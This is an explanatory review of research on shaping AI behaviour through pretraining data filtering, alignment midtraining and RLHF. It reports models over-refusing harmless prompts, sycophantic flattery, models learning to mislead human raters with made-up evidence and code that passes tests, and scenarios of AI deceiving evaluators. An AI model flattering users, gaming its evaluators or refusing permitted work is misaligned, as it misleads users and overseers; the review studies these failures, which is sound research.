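If a filter is 89% accurate, flipping 10% of its decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on text filtered at each level of error. The first small increases in error weakened the filter sharply, and further increases had less and less effect.

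A likely reason is that the model learns from whatever medical text is left. Cutting the share a filter misses from 2% to 1% halves the medical text the model trains on, while cutting it from 41% to 40% barely changes the amount. A small improvement to a good filter can therefore matter more than a large improvement to a poor one.

Random flips are also a fairly lenient test, because a real classifier might miss every passage about one disease. The model could then learn about that disease thoroughly even if the classifier's average error rate were low.

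Rathi and Radford's remedy is to set a lower, stricter threshold and train a larger model. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a corpus has 5 billion medical tokens and 95 billion others. A lenient filter that catches 80% of the medical tokens and wrongly removes 2% of the rest leaves 1 billion medical tokens and 93 billion others. A much stricter filter that catches 99% and wrongly removes 40% leaves 50 million medical tokens and 57 billion others. The stricter filter leaves a twentieth as much medical text but more than half as much other text, and a larger model can learn more from what remains.

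In the experiments, stricter filtering gave a better trade-off between medicine and other subjects as the models grew, but it also made every model somewhat worse at the subjects Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. They tested different thresholds only with their best classifier, not with the ones they had deliberately damaged, so the evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that even a bad classifier can make a good filter. If a classifier confidently gives dangerous text a low score, the filter will miss that text until the threshold is low enough to remove most of the corpus.

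The filters were only slightly worse when a language model labelled whole sentences or documents and each token took the label of the text around it. This is more encouraging for human moderation, because raters could mark sentences, which is far less work than marking words. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels also improved on those labels, while document classifiers did not.

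### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model that knows nothing about a subject might also be bad at recognising it, and so unable to reliably refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused no more of the ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

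Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. If so, the model should struggle to make distinctions within the missing subject, and filtered models were in fact worse than unfiltered ones at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Token removal may therefore help a developer who wants a model to refuse all medical questions, but it may not help one who wants it to refuse only some of them.

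Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied that harder case and reached the opposite conclusion about what a model should know. They trained finished chatbots further on biology papers, with a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. Users never get the marker, and typing it into a question made the models refuse more often.

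The accuracy of the team's main 14-billion-parameter model on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. The model refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while a model that had learned only to refuse turned down 97. In another experiment, the team varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a moderate correlation of 0.54.

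However, the marked model still refused 30% of ordinary virology questions when they were open-ended. The method also assumes that the company keeps the model on its own servers. Someone who could download the model would have all the hazardous knowledge, which is what filtering is supposed to prevent.

### When the same text is wanted and unwanted

In medicine and general biology, a better classifier can at least put the boundary between dangerous and harmless text in the right place. Some subjects have no right place for it because they are dual-use, meaning that vaccine researchers and attackers need the same text. Lee and colleagues mapped virology questions by the activity they produced inside a model, and the region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the ordinary ones. Specialists had already sorted those questions into two sets, whereas a single paragraph of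 a web page can serve both purposes.

More careful rating can't solve this, because raters could agree completely about what a page contains and still have no right answer about whether to delete it. The developer has to decide who should have the knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer wouldn't need to train the second model from scratch, because filtering has most of its effect early in training, and the developer can add the missing text later.

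Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to get versions of a model with and without dangerous knowledge from one training run. The company calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. Its alternative, GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio, adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete that group or leave it in. With four subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

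In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did and was about as resistant to retraining. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that the method still worked with up to 20 topics in a simpler experiment on children's stories. But someone still has to label the virology text, and Anthropic accepts that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The company measured success by how well the models predicted text, not by what they could help someone do, and has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

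### Larger models

All of these experiments used models much smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Even the *Deep Ignorance* models trained on 550 billion tokens, about one twenty-fifth as many as the unique tokens in Beam's training mixture. Large companies publish little about their filters, although Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons knowledge when it trained its open-weight model.

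Rathi and Radford note that a much more capable model might work out the missing knowledge from the remaining text, or learn it from the few pages the filter misses. The results so far suggest otherwise, since filtering had a larger effect on larger models in their experiments, in Anthropic's and in the protein models. But this effect is the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size, and that gap can widen while both models improve.

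When Maiwald and colleagues increased the size of their protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, it still rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, although the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). The filtered models were learning something about viruses from proteins that don't come from viruses. A large filtered model could therefore contain more knowledge of a forbidden subject than a small unfiltered one, and an attacker would care about how much it contains rather than the amount that filtering kept out.

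## Does removing bad text make a model behave better?

Filtering training data may be less effective at improving a model's behaviour than at limiting its knowledge. A model needs technical text to learn virology, but it can learn to insult people or help with a fraud from almost any text. Filtering may even make behaviour worse, because a model trained on little abusive text may be slow to recognise abuse.

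In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed toxic pages from two large corpora, C4 and the Pile. Models trained on the filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. Filtering for quality also made models worse at identifying toxic text and made them write more of it, perhaps because such filters keep well-written toxic pages.

### Adding text from 4chan

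A model that can't recognise abuse may also be harder to train not to write it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by training models with a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so no model was trained on less ordinary text.

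The team treated C4 as clean, though Microsoft classed 2.1% of C4's pages as toxic in its audit. The experiment therefore compares small and large amounts of toxic text, and can't show what happens with none.

The team then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was a written instruction to be respectful. Another was steering, which finds the pattern of internal activity that best separates toxic from harmless sentences and pushes the model away from that pattern as it writes. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of their replies to prompts about 13 demographic groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The correction also raises loss, measured here on ordinary text.

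| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model without correction, but less toxic with any of the corrections. However, medium and strong steering raised its loss more than the C4 model's, so it is fairer to compare the two models at the same loss than at the same steering strength. The 4chan model with medium steering had about the same loss as the C4 model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model scored 8.2 for toxicity and the C4 model 19.8. On a second set of prompts, the 4chan model was slightly more toxic, at 14.3 against 13.3.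 Weak steering hardly raised either model's loss, and with it the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has room for, so rare concepts overlap with unrelated ones. Pushing a model away from toxicity then also pushes it away from whatever overlaps with toxicity. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the overlap shrank as the rare sequences became more common. The team also trained simple classifiers to detect toxic sentences from the language models' internal activity. These were about one percentage point more accurate on average in a model trained with 25% 4chan text, and more of them were highly accurate. Steering uses only the parts of the model where such classifiers work best, so a small average gain could matter.

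But at the higher strengths, steering raised the 4chan model's loss about twice as much as the other model's. If 4chan text had reduced the overlap, steering should have done that model less damage, though the same setting may have steered the 4chan model harder.

Developers usually correct chatbots by further training, and the benefit of including 4chan text in the original training data varied with the method. After further training on example conversations, the toxicity score was 37.6 for the model with 4chan text and 39.3 for the model without it. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the score was 27.5 with 4chan text and 38.9 without.

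Steered models were least toxic when roughly ten per cent of their training text was toxic. Above that share they became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the C4 model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

The approach also depends on the steering staying in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the steering, and would then have the more toxic of the two models. Without steering, automatically generated attack prompts worked on both models at least 80% of the time. With strong steering, they worked 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model. The difference, 15 prompts out of 200, could be chance.

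### Rewriting bad pages

A developer can teach a model about abuse without training it on abusive text. *Safety Pretraining* tested rewriting harmful pages, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers rewrote mildly and moderately harmful pages to explain the harm. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

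All the models refused nearly every harmful request after post-training. Even harmless extra training tends to weaken refusals, so the developers then trained the models briefly on school mathematics and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Web text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with the lowest risk score | 43.8% |
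| Lowest-risk pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model's refusals less durable. But the filter was unusually strict and dropped even mildly sensitive pages, so one aimed only at the worst text might not have the same effect. Each later version builds on the one before, so the table can't show how well refusals or moral lessons would work alone.

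The developers reduced the success rate to about 8% by also inserting a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining. As the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

Some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. SafeLM's developers saw no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that looked harmful. But when *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested the released model, it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for that study's own models of the same size. With different post-training, SafeLM's pretrained version refused 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded against it.

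Rewriting can also lose the facts it is supposed to preserve. One example in *Safety Pretraining* is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, rewritten as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The printed excerpt blames racism and calls lynching a painful part of history. It leaves out the town, the year and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs, all of which a historian would want.

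### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers then tested when a model should first see this material. They added the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and trained the models only on safe pages until then.

Right after pretraining, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model that saw only safe pages was the least safe. This agrees with the earlier result but isn't independent evidence, because the team reused the same data and methods. After the extra mathematics training, starting at 20% worked best. With the search procedure that avoids the warning marker, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

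The filtered model also did worse on trivia questions, answering 6.0% correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on rewritten pages from the start. Sam and colleagues attribute the better scores to the quality of the rewritten text. Another possibility is that the removed pages contained some of the answers.

A model that starts seeing rewritten pages later also sees fewer of them, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't simply rise with the number of rewritten pages. That rules out more pages always being better, but the same pattern would appear if safety peaked at an intermediate number.

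*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* avoids this problem. It attached short first-person comments about values to flagged documents and to an equal amount of harmless text. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in midtraining, the final stage of pretraining. In models with 3 billion parameters, early exposure cut risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than late exposure did. The gap was only about 4 points in a smaller model with less training. Late exposure was enough to help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The advantage of early exposure in the dilemmas also depended on post-training examples written in the same style as the comments.

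The same study trained a model that learned nothing from the flagged documents. Like the unfiltered model, it ranked learning and creativity as its highest values, while the models with early comments put truthfulness and justice first. This suggests that filtering had little effect on the model's values, but the test was weak because the study's classifier had flagged so many harmless documents.

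### Stories about AI

The web contains a lot of fiction and research in which AI systems lie to people or resist being switched off. A model trained on this text might learn that an AI is expected to behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models.

One model was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text after a blocklist had removed about 9% of documents, including most discussion of AI, whether favourable or not. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These were articles, papers and stories about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

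Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions from texts on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. The team generated synthetic documents from 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each. It held back the other 1,503 to test whether what a model learned from the documents carried over to them.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
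|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Doing both brought misaligned choices down to 4% on each set. Adding good examples only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit and took far less compute than starting again. These changes lowered average scores on seven ability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

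The questions are a limited test of behaviour. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% may come from models with no clear tendency either way. The wording can also reveal which answer is correct. In one published example, the misaligned option openly describes deceiving the evaluators, so a model can answer correctly just by picking the action that sounds more respectable. The separate questions share this weakness, since the same model wrote them in the same format.

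Other tests gave weaker results. When the team rewrote classic novels to include a kind AI companion, misaligned choices fell much less, perhaps because the stories had little in common with the questions. On a personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one for traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers moved closer to random. Good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

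### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, including 150,000 safety examples. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples.

The model trained on bad examples now made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned to represent bad behaviour clearly, as the 4chan model may have done, which made the behaviour easier to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because its misaligned choices had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples and before anyone had tried to correct it.

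OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger trial with the same documents. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either good or bad examples, then gave it the kind of training that produces reasoning models. It left out safety training to make any effect of the documents easier to see.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, good examples still helped and bad ones still hurt, though by less than before. On most tests of realistic conversation, the kind of examples the model had read made little difference. Both versions did at least as well as a model that had read neither, and on one test the version with bad examples did better than the one with good examples. On agent tasks, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent,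 so that the model learns good behaviour faster later.

Other researchers have had more success training models on documents that explain a developer's rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical later training adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents about different rules. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour by AI agents.

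A few contrary examples can cancel such an effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter for sharing the work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

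The researchers repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked, it still described and endorsed the charter as readily as before, so a rater who only chatted with the model would have missed the change.

### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues kept dangerous biology out of a model with a filter. They suggest that filtering works when the harm depends on precise knowledge, but fails when it comes from a general tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

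In the shipping experiment, 164 examples changed what the model did without changing what it knew. This is good evidence that a model's tendencies can change independently of its knowledge. That account also fits the finding that models trained only on safe pages more easily lost their tendency to refuse requests.

Other results don't fit, because in them removing bad text weakened models' tendencies to behave badly. Removing text about AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and from 40% to 22% on the separate questions. The toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tested made models write less toxic text, and models trained without 4chan posts were less toxic before correction.

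The hypothesis can only be tested if researchers decide beforehand what counts as knowledge and what counts as a tendency, because almost any tendency can be redescribed as knowledge of how somebody behaves. For example, a defender of the hypothesis could say that the filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed knowledge, because it took out nearly everything a model might read about how AI systems behave.

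Filtering can also fail to remove specific knowledge. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A small model's training data included statements that a certain drug leads to heart failure, but the team removed every text that started from heart failure and named a drug that causes it. From harmless examples, the model learned to reverse such statements. It named a harmful drug in 31% of cases when attackers supplied the first word of its answer, and in 43% after harmless extra training. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem but reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

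The results on refusals are also mixed. Removing medical tokens made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, while removing whole documents made it harder.

The difference may be how easily later training undoes the filter. Filtering can weaken a tendency, but a few examples may bring it back, whereas a model usually needs more text to relearn a science. The evidence for this is still thin. Glarou and Jaggi undid a medical filter with only 100,000 tokens, as measured by a fairly easy test, and the 164 shipping examples contained about as much text.

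Researchers could test this with a subject that involves both knowledge and behaviour, such as fraud. They would separate documents that explain how frauds work from messages in which somebody is committing one. They would then train four models: one on everything, one without the explanations, one without the fraudulent messages and one without either. They would replace whatever they removed with ordinary text of the same length and give all four models the same post-training.

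The tests would measure whether each model can explain a fraud, whether it recognises one, and whether it deceives customers when given a sales target. The team would run them before and after post-training, then again after fine-tuning on growing numbers of fraudulent examples.

If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing the explanations should leave a lasting gap in the model's knowledge, while removing the messages should have little effect on how it treats customers. If the model trained without the messages is still more honest after fine-tuning, filtering can permanently change a tendency. If that model is instead worse at recognising fraud and deceives customers more often after post-training, the developer should have left the messages in.

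## What does a person's rating do to a chatbot's answers?

A model that has read about fraud could write a fraudulent message, but whether it does depends largely on post-training. People's ratings are one of the main tools of post-training, and Cox's report on Project Lily describes how contractors produce them at OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation and a summary of what that user has asked before. The contractor writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several of ChatGPT's answers.

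Under one instruction guide, answers should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Hundreds of people do this work. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points out that other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic uses human review for users who opt in, and Google tells Gemini users that people read some saved chats.

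### How ratings become training

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and raters choose between them. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, or reward, *r*. Training adjusts these scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible under this formula:

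P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Suppose a user asks for a photo caption saying the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A corrects the mistake and answer B repeats it. If raters choose A half the time, the gap is 0, and if they choose it 90% of the time, the gap is about 2.2.

The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this could push the chatbot towards strange text that happens to score well, so the developer also penalises it for drifting from its starting point. Training aims for the highest value of

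average reward − β × drift

where drift measures how far the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Real training only approximates this. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a stronger pull towards high rewards. An answer that the model would never have given stays at zero whatever its reward, so ratings amplify or suppress what a model already does.

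In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reported that models trained with human feedback followed users' intentions much better than GPT-3 did, and were more truthful and less toxic.

### Random mistakes mostly cancel out

Raters misread questions, and some score the same answer differently when they meet it again, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. Suppose 90% of raters truly prefer the answer that corrects the caption, but random mistakes reverse 20% of all ratings. The correct answer still wins 74% of the time:

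0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The reward gap falls by roughly half, from 2.2 to 1.05, but the correct answer keeps the higher reward. If the chatbot started out giving the two answers equally often and β is 0.25, training would raise the correct answer's share to 99.98% with perfect ratings and 98.5% with the faulty ones. Collecting more ratings also helps, because it makes the estimate of the 74% more precise.

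Random mistakes do cause a less obvious problem by hiding how bad an answer is. Suppose 99% of raters would reject an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The true reward gap is 4.6, but reversing 20% of the ratings cuts it to 1.35. That is only slightly more than the 1.05 for the false caption, though the dangerous advice is far more harmful.

### Shared tastes grow

A majority vote can't remove a bias that all the raters share, and training on their ratings can enlarge it. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and its flattering and plain answers are otherwise equally good. If raters choose the flattering answer 73% of the time, it earns a reward advantage of 1. With β at 0.25, training multiplies its probability by exp(4), or about 54.6, before rescaling:

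(0.1 × 54.6) ÷ (0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9) ≈ 0.86

The chatbot now flatters in 86% of its answers. The table shows the results for weaker biases and for a heavier penalty, all starting from 10%.

| Raters choose the flattering answer | Reward advantage | Flattering answers after training, β = 1 | Flattering answers after training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 12% | 23% |
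| 60% | 0.41 | 14% | 36% |
| 73% | 1 | 23% | 86% |

A million more ratings from similar people would confirm the 73% figure, and the chatbot would remain just as flattering. Raising β to 1 limits the damage, but it also limits what training can correct. With β at 1, the correct answer's share in the caption example with faulty ratings would reach only 74%.

Flattery is only one possible bias. If raters consistently prefer the more cautious answer, the chatbot learns to refuse too often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could also create a bias. Prolonged stress might change which answers raters prefer, and if it usually moves them in the same direction, averaging their ratings wouldn't remove the change, even when they work independently. This is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't measure the effect. Most public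 evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether raters favour sycophantic answers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Still, a 56% preference more than doubles the share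 of flattering answers in the last column of the table.

Users are sometimes right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, therefore used an AI grader to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 299 test answers, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

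| Type of user claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Mistaken moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, much of the preference for agreement was reasonable because the user was right. But a reward model could still learn from these cases to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

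The differences between the datasets suggest that the way ratings are collected affects how biased they are. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Shapira and colleagues suspect that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result for mistaken moral claims fits this idea, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test it.

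In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher, both when they imagined a situation and when they talked to a chatbot themselves. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that in personal-advice data, the answers raters preferred had more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

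*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that approval generally rose as answers became mildly supportive and fell once they became openly sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary assistant got higher average ratings for satisfaction and trust than sycophantic versions. An objective version scored clearly lower than the ordinary one, with 3.76 against 4.41 for satisfaction and 3.73 against 4.26 for trust. Raters will therefore probably mark down blatant flattery, but they may reward a mild bias towards the user because it feels like good service.

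Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models learn to favor answers that agree with the user. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore reduce sycophancy where raters reward correction.

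### Answers that only look right

A rater can also reward a wrong answer simply because the mistake is hard to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge a short program it had written. After RLHF, they approved more of the models' work, although it was hardly more often correct.

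| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for general chat | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the raters thought to run.

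However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reports a serious flaw in the experiment's code, which cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When the researchers supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges.

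The original figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but they show what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the answer. Human raters can't always check it either. The judges had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

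### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead people, and note that this has already happened with user feedback. The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI later admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

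The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect in 14 models, which wrongly agreed with users about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came just before the question.

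OpenAI had run several checks before the release:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prepared tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI released the update because users had liked it. By Sunday 27 April it could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

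The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, they will probably also prefer a flattering model in a trial, and a larger trial would only make the mistaken result look more certain. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, and their unease turned out to be justified. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over concerns about behaviour, even when user trials look good.

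The episode is strong evidence that user approval can be a poor reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It is also weaker evidence about paid raters, who work from written instructions and have no personal stake in the conversation.

### Flattery that starts before the ratings

If ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic when it trains on them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table averages their results across the three models.

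| Test of sycophancy | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The scores taken right after pretraining are the least reliable, because models at that stage often fail to hold a coherent conversation. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for sycophancy in the example answers as well as in the preference data.

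This is good evidence against blaming ratings alone, but the models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers chose the training data for each stage. A different set of ratings could have a larger effect. Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a model after RLHF than in its pre-RLHF counterpart. Ratings may also indirectly influence the example answers. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, people or existing models write such answers. An existing model may already have learned flattery from earlier ratings.

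### Can developers get better ratings?

One way to address these problems is to hire raters who know the subject. They are more likely to spot a false claim, and their expertise matters more as models improve. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human ratings can still improve them. But experts who can judge long answers are hard to hire, and they may disagree. A reward model trained on the psychiatrists' scores in the study by Jafari and colleagues would learn each psychiatrist's approach to therapy along with the quality of the answers.

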